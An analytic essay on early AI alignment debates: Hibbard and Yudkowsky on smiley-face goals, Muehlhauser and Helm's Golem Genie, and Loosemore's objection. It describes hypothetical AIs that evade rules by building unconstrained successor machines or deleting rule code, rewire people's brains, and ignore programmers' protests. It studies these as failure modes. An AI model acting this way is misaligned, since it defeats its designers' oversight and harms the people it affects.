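In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he asked whether such a system would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human. He also asked whether a powerful enough system that did so would end up covering the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build hard-wired recognition more accurate than any human's, which would "certainly not be fooled". (The proceedings paper quotes this answer but misdates it to 2004.) In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the example contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

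Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thought that Hibbard had expressed the opinion of most laypeople.

Yudkowsky answers with a thought experiment about an AI with a video camera. Its teachers show it a smiling man, a cat, a frowning woman, a smiling woman and a snow-topped mountain, and label only the two smiling people as positive. The teachers might call the concept it learns "HAPPINESS", but Yudkowsky recommended a meaningless name like G0034. He took this advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 had warned his colleagues about naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped those parts had.

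An invented example shows what can go wrong. Let *s*, from 0 to 1, measure how strongly an image shows the shape of a smile, and let *p* be 1 if a living person is present and 0 if not. One classifier scores each image by *F* = *s* and another by *G* = *s* × *p*. Each labels an image positive if its score is above 0.5.

| Image | *s* | *p* | *F* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling man | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
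| Cat | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Frowning woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smiling woman | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Snow-topped mountain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Molecular smiley face (not in training) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two classifiers label each of the five training images the same way, so testing the AI on those images can't show which one it has learned. But *F* gives the smiley face the highest possible score, while *G* gives it the lowest.

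The difference would hardly matter for sorting photographs, since few show molecular smiley faces. But Hibbard's machine would try to bring about whatever scored highest. Suppose that a tonne of matter can support one smiling woman or make smiley faces weighing a billionth of a gram each. *F* gives the woman a score of 0.9 and the smiley faces a total of 10¹⁵. A classifier that makes one mistake in a million may be excellent at recognising things and still be a disastrous goal, because a powerful optimizer will search for the mistake.

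Hibbard's reply, that even simple neural networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones, is fair for this particular example. A teacher could eliminate *F* by adding one smiley face to the training set and labelling it negative. But that would correct a mistake somebody had already thought of. In the proceedings, Yudkowsky claimed only that after a million examples the simplest boundary around the positive cases "may not exclude every possible tiny molecular smiley-face". In the long version, he wrote that it is "by no means trivial" to assume the boundary would exclude them all. Both are modest claims about what training guarantees, and neither gives the probability of failure.

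Learning *G* would not be enough either. If surgeons fixed a man's face in a permanent grin, *s* and *p* would both be 1, and he would score higher than the woman who is enjoying herself. Yudkowsky made the same point on a larger scale. Even if the classifier excluded every smiley face and microscopic doll, the AI would still aim to fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. Smiles usually go with happiness in ordinary life, but that may stop being true once something powerful is trying to produce smiles. If the designers aimed at happiness itself, they would have to specify which physical states are the kind people value and which are only "tiny molecular pleasure centers being endlessly stimulated". Yudkowsky doubted that examples available on present-day Earth could teach the difference.

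Much of this came from Yudkowsky's blog post *Magical Categories*. He dropped the story of the tanks and the weather from the proceedings version, along with the post's mockery. In the post, he asked "what could possibly go wrong", called Hibbard's reply "indignant", and repeated Hibbard's charge that Yudkowsky preferred "drama over reason".

### What "stupid" means

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about which part of the AI the recogniser belongs to. Hibbard counted recognition as part of intelligence, so an AI that mistook smiley faces for people would be unintelligent. In his 2001 plan, however, the recogniser also defines the AI's goal. An AI could have an accurate model of the world, including the facts that smiley faces are not people and that people would be horrified to see the galaxy filled with smiley faces, and still have *F* as its goal. In the expected-utility formula,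 its knowledge would be in P and *F* would be its U.

It also matters when designers set the AI's goal. In the 2001 plan, relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness and designers then hard-wire the result. In his 2006 defence, Hibbard appealed to the much better recognition that would exist once people could build a superintelligence. That technology would help if designers waited for it before setting the goal, but once they had hard-wired a cruder recogniser, the superintelligence's own skill at recognising things would not help.

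Yudkowsky explained on the mailing list why the mistake might not be noticed in time. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to punish it for making them. Once it can, he told Hibbard, "your frantic frowns are outweighed" by the enormous number of smiley faces.

Yudkowsky also distinguished between telling two images apart and putting them in the right class. Hibbard quoted this part of the argument in his next message, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard 2006). Any computer can tell a smile from a smiley, since they are different strings of ones and zeros. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had learned from 3 smiles, labelled positive, and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. It later meets 18 new items, including 2 smiles, 3 smileys, several galaxies and a couple of nanofactories. Whether the positive class should have two members or five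 depends on what the AI took from the first 15 pictures, not on anything in the new items. He added that the army might have wanted a detector of cloudy days and been dismayed that its "stupid" network had learned to detect tanks.

In the long version of the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that Hibbard still seemed to think no superintelligence would be "stupid enough" to misinterpret its code when the code's purpose was so obvious. He added in a parenthesis that "stupid" here is the "Humean-projective form" of "ranking low in preference". David Hume thought that people project their feelings onto things and mistake them for properties of those things. On this view, someone who calls the smiley faces stupid seems to be describing the AI's lack of ability but is really expressing how little they want smiley faces. Yudkowsky said the same of "pointless", which he explained as a projection of "activity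 not leading to preference satisfaction".

People also call an action stupid when it defeats the agent's own goal, as when a chess player who wants to win carelessly loses her queen. An AI with the goal *F* isn't stupid in this sense, because making smiley faces serves its goal. Hibbard could fairly call an AI stupid if it wanted people to be happy but filled the galaxy with smiley faces because its camera was faulty. The remark therefore answers Hibbard only if the AI's goal really is as crude as *F*, and it doesn't show that training would produce such a goal.

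This parenthesis is the closest the paper comes to the possibility claim, and the six-page proceedings version omits it. That version includes the points that code doesn't correct itself and that examples may fail to convey a concept, but it contains little about an AI that understands the concept perfectly well and isn't motivated by it. Readers have since disagreed about whether the Hibbard passage predicts an AI that fails to learn the concept or one that learns it but isn't motivated by it.

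### Hibbard's revisions

The long version also contains the sentence "As far as I know, Hibbard has still not abandoned his proposal", which was only partly right. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would go on learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and its reward would be agreement from the people it currently recognised. Another would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward. In June 2006 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he repudiated his earlier view that recognition should be hard-wired. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he was not sure that the old design would inevitably fail.

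He still wanted to reward a machine for the long-term happiness of humanity, but by then he had thought about several ways this could go wrong. The machine should treat the dead as being as unhappy as possible, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. It should combine people's happiness by a method like averaging, so that it would have no motive simply to increase their number. And it should give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, a view that also appears in his *SIAI CV critique* of December 2005. This plan was more complicated than the "single moral value" in the long version's abstract. But each rule prevents one bad outcome that somebody has foreseen, like the patches to the wish about the burning building. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

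The design with continued learning answers part of Yudkowsky's criticism, since a recogniser that keeps learning could correct a mistake like *F*. Hibbard argued that people broadly agree about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. The difficulty is then whose agreement counts. Yudkowsky pictured an AI making "tiny molecular speakers" that chirped "Yes! Good job!" The 2004 design also rewards the recogniser for agreement from whatever it currently counts as human, so if it began to count the speakers as human, their approval would confirm the mistake. Hibbard could reply that a good learner would never begin to count them as human, but he had no algorithm to show this with, and he said himself that the necessary algorithms were still unknown.

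Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's old and new designs did not differ in any important way, but in 2006 he offered to add a footnote to his book chapter saying that the proposal had changed. The 2011 proceedings paper quotes the 2001 plan, including the sentence about hard-wiring, without mentioning the change.

Hibbard went further in a September 2012 note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", which is listed on his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. The plan had appeared in that column. He also wrote a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour for the 2012 AGI conference. That December the Singularity Institute gave it a prize for the best paper on AGI safety, and he became one of the Institute's research associates.

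### Leaving something out

Yudkowsky next supposed that the problem of boundaries had been solved. He took a list of things that the philosopher William Frankena thought people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. He asked whether it would be wise to build a superintelligence that maximized the total of these values, even if programmers had an exact definition of each one and knew how much weight to give it.

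He worried that the list might be incomplete, because an AI can still affect things that its goal doesn't mention. Deep Blue's utility function did not mention how many pieces stood on black squares, yet its play kept changing that number. An AI that valued only life and happiness would treat freedom the same way. Suppose it can either look after 1,000 free people with a happiness of 8 each, or rewire their brains so that they no longer need freedom and have a happiness of 8.1. The totals are 8,000 and 8,100, so it rewires them, and they lose all their freedom for a gain of just over 1 per cent. If the programmers had given each free person even one extra point, the first option would have scored 9,000 and the AI would have left their brains alone.

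Yudkowsky called the danger of leaving one value out of an AI's goal the "one-wrong-number problem", because dialling nine of the ten digits of his telephone number correctly does not connect the caller to 90% of him. The comparison is too strong as a general rule, since some omissions do little harm, such as leaving the vanilla out of a cake. The damage depends on whether the AI can get more of what it values by giving up what was left out. An AI that values happiness but not freedom will sacrifice freedom if doing so produces more happiness. If free people were also the happiest, the AI would have no reason to sacrifice freedom, even though its goal left it out.

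Yudkowsky took the idea from *Fake Utility Functions* and *Value is Fragile* and softened it considerably. On the blog he had written that a single blow could shatter all value, but in the 2011 paper he wrote only that a utility function that is 90% complete or accurate "may not produce 90% of the utility". This weaker claim allows for errors that lose little value as well as errors that lose all of it.

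### Would a cosmopolitan mind?

Some AGI researchers thought it parochial to want the future to inherit human values. They were happy for machines to find their own values, even if nothing human survived. The long version of the paper is partly addressed to these researchers, and in it Yudkowsky argued that the results of this approach would disappoint them by their own standards.

A researcher like this has fairly demanding wishes for the future, though she thinks she is indifferent to it. She might look forward to minds without bodies that compose strange music, explore the galaxy and enjoy one another's company. She doesn't mind whether they look human or enjoy food, but she does want curiosity, beauty and friendship, which she learned to value by being human. If she lets a machine pursue whatever goal it happens to have, and that goal is making smiley faces, there will be no music or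 friendship.

*In Praise of Boredom* had suggested what a cosmopolitan standard might contain. Yudkowsky warned that listing its contents was "a fool's errand", but he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top. He wrote that if an alien species had evolved just these, "we might even want to be friends", and that a future without any one of them would lose most of its expected value. He was therefore willing to welcome minds very unlike human ones, as long as they shared a few human traits that he did not expect to arise by accident.

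Any ambitious machine might have something like curiosity, because exploring is useful. It might go on finding new problems for millions of years as it spread across a galaxy. Its behaviour would then be varied for a long time, but only as a means of producing more smiley faces, and there might be nobody to enjoy the variety.

The argument works against researchers who expect a hands-off future to be wonderful, but not against someone who doesn't care what replaces humanity, because nothing could disappoint that person. It also relies on the default claim, since a hands-off policy would turn out well if machines left to themselves usually came to value friendship and discovery. In the long version's abstract, Yudkowsky stated flatly that abandoning human values "will yield" worthless futures. The proceedings version keeps one sentence of the argument, in which he wrote that an AI needs to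 learn human values in detail, "not to bind all future intelligences to the exact present form of humankind", but only to keep the galaxy from filling up with smiley faces.

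## How did Muehlhauser and Helm turn the wish-granting genie into an argument about machine ethics?

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm applied the argument to machine ethics, where philosophers and engineers ask what moral principles a machine should follow. While Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump granted one man's wish about his mother, they imagined a genie that would enforce an entire moral theory throughout the universe. They asked whether philosophers had devised any theory suitable for it to enforce.

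Muehlhauser and Helm wrote their chapter for Eden, Moor and colleagues' academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, where it is titled "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". They had already used that title for an abstract in November 2011. The Institute's own copy of the chapter, which contains minor changes, is titled *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. According to MIRI's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013), four of the book's 20 chapters came from the Institute's researchers and research associates.

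### "Machine superoptimizer"

Muehlhauser and Helm avoided the word "superintelligence" because "intelligence" sounds like praise. They cited surveys in which laypeople expected intelligent people to be careful and efficient, and did not expect them to be dishonest or unreliable. Chinese respondents also tended to expect modesty. They suspected that these expectations came from the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by how one feels about it. On this explanation, people like intelligence, so they assume that whoever has more of it has more of other good qualities.

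Muehlhauser and Helm accused J. Storrs Hall of a similar mistake. Hall had supported his hope for virtuous machines partly by pointing out that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They replied that the explanation might lie in human brains and societies, which have little to do with machine intelligence. For example, a clever person may avoid crime because he has a good job to lose, a reason that wouldn't apply to a machine.

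According to Muehlhauser and Helm, AI researchers who call a machine intelligent mean something close to "optimal goal fulfillment in a wide variety of environments". The two called this ability optimization power, and a machine with a vast amount of it a "machine superoptimizer". If its goal is to maximize paperclips, it will be very good at maximizing them. But its optimization power gives no reason to expect it to be honest, or modest enough to decide that it has made enough paperclips and should take up another goal.

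Muehlhauser and Helm added that optimization power does not suggest that the machine will be "amenable to moral argument". This is the nearest they came to the possibility claim. A machine could follow an argument against turning a hospital into paperclips, correctly predict which people the argument would persuade, and turn the hospital into paperclips anyway. They denied only that optimization power makes a machine honest or open to argument. A superoptimizer might still be honest for some other reason, such as how its makers trained it.

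Muehlhauser and Helm also denied that a superoptimizer needs "understanding" in the philosopher John Searle's sense. Searle had argued in 1980 that a computer could answer questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding Chinese. Muehlhauser and Helm set that dispute aside because a machine that achieves its goals is just as powerful whether or not Searle would say it understands anything. The gap between knowing human values and caring about them doesn't depend on Searle's kind of understanding either, because a machine can use what it knows about those values to predict and plan even if it lacks that understanding.

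Readers disagreed about the word "superoptimizer" when Muehlhauser and Helm shared *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* in early 2012. One promised to stop saying "superintelligence", and another thought the older word was fine. A third liked "superoptimizer" but complained that one sentence made it sound as if renaming the machine would change its behavior. The third reader had a point. The new word removes a bias, but someone who thinks that enormous skill at achieving goals would bring moral insight could believe the same of a superoptimizer, and answering them would take an argument.

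### The Golem Genie

The thought experiment begins with an unstoppably powerful genie who says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them precisely throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm named it the Golem Genie after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what its owner says. In their example, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

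Fifty years is not long, given moral philosophy's record so far. Philosophers test a moral theory by looking for cases where it gives a repugnant answer, and they usually find some. Hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself, implies that a person ought to spend the rest of his life plugged into a machine that stimulates pleasure. A theory based on duties might imply that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought not to stop to save the victim of a car crash. Philosophers repair the theories, and others find new counterexamples. Muehlhauser and Helm called this a "moral theory merry-go-round".

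With a genie, these counterexamples become predictions about what would happen. A hedonist with an ordinary job can ignore the pleasure machine because he can't build one, and in daily life, following his theory mostly means being pleasant to people and enjoying his meals. A genie acting on the same theory, with the power to build the machine for everyone, would have no reason not to. Theories that lead to similar behavior in ordinary life could therefore produce very different universes if somebody had the power to carry them out in full.

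Muehlhauser and Helm expected the genie to produce bad results because of two properties. "Superpower" means that the genie can reshape reality and will achieve its goals by efficient methods that people do not expect. "Literalness" means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", so it acts against common sense and misses the subtlety of what people value. A literal servant with little power would do only limited harm, such as ruining a dish, and a powerful genie with common sense might ask a few questions before acting on a wish to "maximize pleasure".

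Muehlhauser and Helm held that a machine superoptimizer would have the same two properties as the genie. They wrote that its pursuit of its goal "will not be mediated" by common sense, which they described in the same sentence as a set of human psychological adaptations "not necessarily present in an artificially designed mind". That description supports only the claim that such a machine could lack common sense. The prediction that it will lack common sense would need evidence about how people are likely to build AI.

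Two readers of the draft had doubts about the genie. One found it forced, and suspected that people who understood "superoptimizer" would not need it and that it would not help anyone else. The other noticed that it hardly appears again after it is introduced. This is also true of the final version of the chapter, where Muehlhauser and Helm give the moral theories to the superoptimizer instead.

### Pleasure and desire

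An engineer who wants a machine to maximize pleasure must first define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm tried a definition from neuroscience. According to the research they cited, pleasure is a "gloss" that "hedonic hotspots" in the ventral pallidum and other parts of the brain add to sensations, not a sensation itself. The same taste of soup can be delicious or merely warm, depending on what the hotspots do. A superoptimizer with this definition could use drugs or surgery to add the greatest possible gloss to every sensation. It could also restructure people's brains so that they got maximum pleasure from one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground.

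If the engineer defined pleasure more broadly, as anything that works as a reward signal, the machine would not need people. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each running its reward signal at the highest possible number. If the engineer instead told the machine to minimize suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone.

Muehlhauser and Helm concluded from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. A hedonist could answer that the dislike is a prejudice and that a world full of tiny happy minds is splendid. Muehlhauser and Helm had no proof that the hedonist is wrong, and did not claim one. They had set aside the question of whether morality has a basis in nature or is a systematic error, and asked only whether a moral theory would produce a universe that we want.

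A superoptimizer told to satisfy people's desires might change those desires instead, even though this goal seems safer because it leaves each person to decide what is good for them. The chapter gives two reasons. One is that people's preferences are often incoherent. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will always wish he had a different drink. The other is that satisfying one person's desire may frustrate someone else's.

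For example, suppose that two sisters each want sole ownership of their late mother's piano, and that each also wants to keep the mind she has. A machine that leaves their brains alone can satisfy three of these four desires, or 75 per cent. If it rewires both sisters so that all they want is to lie on the floor, it can satisfy 100 per cent of their desires. A machine that tries to satisfy the highest percentage of desires will therefore rewire them if it counts whatever desires people have at the time, but not if it counts only the desires they have today, because rewiring would satisfy at most one of those four.

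Designers could fix the date, but the machine would then hold the sisters to today's desires even after they had changed their minds for good reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm thought a better theory of this general kind was the most promising approach, and they proposed using the desires people would have if they knew more and had reflected further.

Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they could not show that every moral theory would turn out badly. They listed more than a dozen they had no room to consider and invited readers to put these through the "machine superoptimizer test" themselves. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* later cited their chapter as a typical negative result, that human values are too complex for a simple formula, and then argued more constructively that thinking about machines can help people choose an ethical system.

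### Rules outside and inside the goals

Some machine ethicists preferred to give machines rules. Muehlhauser and Helm first raised problems familiar from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which rules conflict or fail to cover a case. Even a single rule can be impossible to follow. A robot surgeon that must never harm a human will harm a patient with appendicitis whether or not it cuts him open.

Their main argument concerns a rule that designers add outside the machine's goals, to restrict how the machine may pursue them. Muehlhauser and Helm expected a superoptimizer to treat such a rule as an obstacle. It could delete the code containing the rule or build new machines without it. To prevent this, people would have to out-think something much better at planning than they are.

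The factory AI, for example, can make 60 million paperclips under its contract with the town, or 100 million if it seizes the town's steel. Its designers add a rule that it must never seize steel. But it can still build a second machine that has the same goal and no such rule. Building that machine reduces output by 2 million paperclips, so the total is 98 million if the second machine succeeds. The first machine prefers this plan because it yields more paperclips than the contract does, and the plan doesn't break its rule.

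The designers could also forbid the AI to build other machines or edit its own code. If its program discards forbidden actions before comparing the rest, it can discard deleting the rule too. Muehlhauser and Helm made deletion sound easier than it would be in such a design. Their point about loopholes is harder to answer, because the AI's goals still favor the outcome the rule prevents, and it will use any route to that outcome that the designers forgot to forbid.

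Designers might therefore make obeying a rule such as "do not harm humans" one of the machine's goals. Muehlhauser and Helm thought this would "fare no better", because such a rule is difficult to specify. People disagree about what counts as harm or as human. If the designers defined harm as the neural activity behind pain, the machine could numb everyone and then do anything to them without breaking the rule.

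This is a fair objection to the rule they chose, which relies on the word "harm" to cover most of human morality. Other rules may need much less. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a more recent essay, makes a case for such rules, arguing that the motives that matter most are motives to reject "options for rogue behavior", which apply to an AI's actions more than to the long-term future it wants. An AI that strongly objected to copying itself to another computer without permission would need good concepts of copying and permission, but not a definition of a good life. Such motives might be imperfect and still produce safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI met, though a machine with the genie's powers would meet a great many.

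Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected the idea of letting a machine learn moral principles from examples, using the story of the neural network and the tanks to show why. They quoted Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's version, in which the tanks were photographed on sunny days, whereas in Yudkowsky's version they were photographed on cloudy days. They concluded that the design of a goal system "must be explicit to be safe". But they also held that nobody can state human values explicitly, which left designers very few options. Their proposal about reflective desires was an attempt to find one.

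### Evidence from psychology and neuroscience

Muehlhauser and Helm knew that imaginary genies are weak evidence, so they turned to experiments. In one, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to hand over the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained their choice with answers such as "I like her smile", about a woman who had looked solemn. In another case, researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain, which surgeons had disconnected from the left. He got up and walked, and when asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

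These results suggest that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and often get them wrong. If so, designers cannot find out what people value just by asking them. The results do not show that the values are complex, since a person might have one simple desire and still be mistaken about it.

The chapter's evidence on moral judgment has held up less well. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that people judge differently near freshly baked bread, in a room with a trace of foul-smelling spray, and when they feel clean. The title of the study they cited for the bread mentions task performance and helping, neither of which is moral judgment. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 experiments on disgust and moral judgment and found a small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A larger replication of a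 related experiment on cleanliness also found no effect.

Losing these studies does the argument little damage and may even help it. If the smell of a room changes a person's verdict on theft, that shows their judgment is unreliable, not that their values are complex. Muehlhauser and Helm had also asked readers to trust their own dislike of a universe full of tiny happy minds, but that reaction would be poor evidence about what people value if a bad smell could sway it.

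Their last evidence came from neuroeconomics, which studies how brains make choices. Researchers had found neurons in primates whose firing rates encode how much the animal expects to value each possible action. At least two processes contribute to these valuations. A "model-free" process repeats actions that brought rewards before, and a "model-based" one uses a model of the world to work towards goals. The valuations also shift with a reference point, such as what the person is looking at or already owns. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

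The evidence supports "dynamic" fairly well. It supports "complex" only if a complicated mechanism must produce complicated values, and it need not. A heating system may have elaborate wiring and only keep the house at 19 degrees. The moral theories provide a better argument for complexity, because each short formula left out something that people turned out to want.

The book includes a one-page reply by Jordi Vallverdú, who accepted the word "superoptimizer" but little else. Vallverdú objected that ethics has no universal foundations, since each community has its own codes, and that nobody can discover the "true values" of ethics. This partly misses Muehlhauser and Helm's argument, because they were asking what people want and had set aside the question of moral truth. But it does cast doubt on their use of "we", since different communities may want different universes. Vallverdú also objected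 that an agent's body shapes its emotions and ethics, so superoptimizers with unfamiliar bodies would surely have their own ethics. If that is right, people have another reason to worry, because nothing guarantees that the machines' ethics would take us into account.

### Is a literal machine ignorant or indifferent?

A machine could be "literal" in two different ways. Suppose a town bans furniture on the pavement to keep it clear for wheelchairs, and an inspector fines a baker who put out a chair for a customer who felt faint. The inspector may be new and have no idea what the ban is for. Or he may know its purpose, and know that the council would never have objected to the chair, but fine the baker anyway because his job is to apply the text. Explaining the ban's purpose would help only in the first case.

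In Muehlhauser and Helm's definition, the genie "recognizes" only precise specifications, so it seems unable to understand anything vaguer, including what its owner obviously meant. Their remark that a superoptimizer may be unmoved by moral argument seems to describe a machine that understands the argument but doesn't care about it.

Most of Muehlhauser and Helm's examples require the machine to understand people. A machine cannot rewire people to be satisfied lying on the ground unless it understands very well what they desire now and how their brains produce those desires. A machine that gets around the intentions behind a rule, in ways its designers could not imagine, has probably worked out what they would try to prevent. Such a machine may still be literal in the sense that its goal contains only what the designers wrote down, however much it knows about what they left out. This is the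 idea in the 2013 slogan that the genie knows but does not care.

The chapter never quite says this, and one of its footnotes contains both ideas without separating them. In it Muehlhauser and Helm quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1984 that people who leave the choice of means to their servants may find out too late that "our goals have been misinterpreted", which is a failure of understanding. A few lines later Minsky feared that a small accident of design would lead powerful machines "to place their goals ahead of" ours, which would be a failure of motivation.

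The genie story makes the ambiguity worse. The genie learns its moral theory by hearing somebody state it, so it must be able to interpret speech. A listener who hears "maximize pleasure" and ignores the speaker's tone, purpose or horrified expression is interpreting badly. This problem need not arise with a computer program, because nobody has to tell it its goal in English.

### Loosemore's objection

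Richard Loosemore, who had co-written a chapter of the same book arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable, attacked this weak point in the Golem Genie story. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he considered an AI that is told to maximize human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The programmers protest that the plan plainly results from a design error. Loosemore thought the frightening story works only if the AI answers "I don't care."

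Loosemore argued that no coherent machine could give this answer. An intelligent AI would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts may not match anything definite in the world, new information may overturn its beliefs, its probabilities may be wrong, and it often runs out of time to finish a search. When its builders point to overwhelming evidence that a plan is a mistake, it should consider that it may be wrong. A machine that refuses must follow what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, treating its own conclusions as beyond question. It would then believe both "I know I am fallible" and "I must behave as if I am infallible". He read the chapter's definition of literalness as a clear statement of this doctrine.

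He added in the longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, that an AI which ignored such evidence once would presumably have done so all its life. It would have made too many foolish plans while developing to ever become superintelligent.

The best reply is that the AI has made no mistake in its reasoning. An early commenter on the longer version supposed that programmers write code to maximize "benevolence" as defined by a predicate called B001. The AI may discover that B001 is not what people mean by benevolence, but it will go on maximizing B001 because that is what the code makes it do. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another reply to Loosemore, adds that such an AI would listen to the protests, update its beliefs, and understand "perfectly well" that nobody wanted the drip.

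Some invented numbers show why this involves no contradiction. Suppose that the drip would give B001 a value of 100 if it worked and 0 if it failed, while building hospitals would reliably give 60. The AI knows that it makes errors, and puts the chance that the drip will work at 95 per cent. Then

EU(drip) = 0.95 × 100 = 95

EU(hospitals) = 60.

The programmers now protest. The AI becomes almost certain that they never meant this, but their protest isn't evidence that the drip would fail to raise B001. The figures therefore stay at 95 and 60, though they would change if the programmers could switch the AI off. The AI has allowed for its own fallibility throughout.

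A second AI values the drip at 100 if the programmers meant it and 0 if they did not, and values hospitals at 60 either way. Let *q* be its probability that they meant the drip, so that the drip's expected utility is EU(drip) = 100*q*. If *q* is 0.9 at first, the drip's expected utility is 90, and the AI prefers it to hospitals. After the protest, *q* falls to 0.01 and the drip's expected utility falls to 1, so the AI builds hospitals. Both AIs have learned the same fact about the programmers, but it changes what the second one does because that AI's utility function refers to their intentions.

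Loosemore's charge of incoherence therefore holds for an AI that is trying to do what its makers meant but ignores what they say they meant, and not for an AI with the goal B001. His argument about the AI's childhood also fails for an AI with that goal, because its beliefs are accurate and it learns from evidence as well as anyone. When it was still too weak to put people on drips, it might have raised B001 by helping them in ordinary ways.

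He replied that the B001 comment merely repeated the story he had already refuted. He also insisted that he was using "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and that his essay was about the mismatch between that sense and the code. But his argument works only if the mismatch is an error by the AI's own standards. The programmers made an error when they wrote B001, and the AI can know this without having made an error itself.

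Loosemore could still call the machine unintelligent. He pointed out that we would doubt the sanity of a man who proposed to make everyone happy in bottles, and he thought any definition of intelligence should start from the seven billion existing intelligent beings. He can define the word that way, but doing so would not help the people on the drip. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had anticipated the dispute in their own chapter for Eden and colleagues, where they defined intelligence as optimization power because that is what could affect us. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether a machine can think was "about as relevant" as asking whether submarines can swim.

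His criticism is stronger against the chapter's wording. If literalness means that a machine understands only precise language, it is a defect of intelligence, and it is fair to ask how a machine with that defect could outwit humanity. Muehlhauser and Helm could answer that the literalness lies in the machine's goal rather than in its understanding, but they did not say so.

Loosemore also asked a good question about Yudkowsky's AI that rewires its programmers' brains so that they approve of its code. If the AI is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts, why did it not check before rewiring them? If the AI's only goal is for the programmers to be satisfied, rewiring them is a good plan. Loosemore had in mind an AI that must get permission for every plan, including that one. His design is better, and it shows that the bad outcome depends on how the designers write the check.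 But they would still have to define what counts as asking and as a free answer, so his claim that a "trivial" change removes the danger is too optimistic.

Loosemore also had a broader complaint, that the frightening stories all assume a logical AI with explicit goal statements and a utility function to maximize. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The machine's motives would work the same way as its thinking, so a huge amount of context would bear on every plan and no single badly written line could ruin everything. This counts against the default claim, since Muehlhauser and Helm had assumed a utility function and given little reason to think that engineers would build one. The most capable AI systems since then have been neural networks, which are closer to swarm relaxation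 than to a logical AI with explicit goals.

It does not affect the possibility claim. Loosemore's examples of swarm relaxation intelligence were human beings, who understand context very well but are not all kind. For example, the swindler who courts the widow makes no logical error when he takes her money.

Loosemore ended by predicting that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its internal contradiction and recommend its own redesign, after which code that checks its makers' intentions would determine whether each plan went ahead. An AI that wanted to do what its makers meant might well recommend this, but one with the goal B001 would find no contradiction to remove and would expect the redesign to leave it with less B001.

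## What part did the gap play in the case about an intelligence explosion?

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote for people already working on machine ethics. The Institute's broader case, for everyone else, was that machines might improve their own design, far surpass people and destroy them unintentionally. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) makes this case in a few pages. Muehlhauser's 2011 version is now MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. He and Anna Salamon then wrote a longer version, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), for Eden and colleagues' collection.

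The idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, which could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Muehlhauser's quotation in the FAQ ends just before that condition. The gap between knowing and caring bears on the condition because a machine might know how people could control it and not be willing to tell them.

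### Indifference, not malice

In a section of the 2010 overview headed "Indifference, Not Malice", Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that AIs might compete with people for resources. They argued that a superintelligent AI with access to data networks and robots could "harvest all available solar, chemical, and nuclear energy", some of which people need to live. They dismissed the "robot rebellion", in which AIs resent their low status as a primate might.

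1. The first AI that can do AI research about as well as people might become superintelligent before anyone has developed adequate safety measures.
2. Many AIs, once they have modified themselves, will act to maximize some goal.
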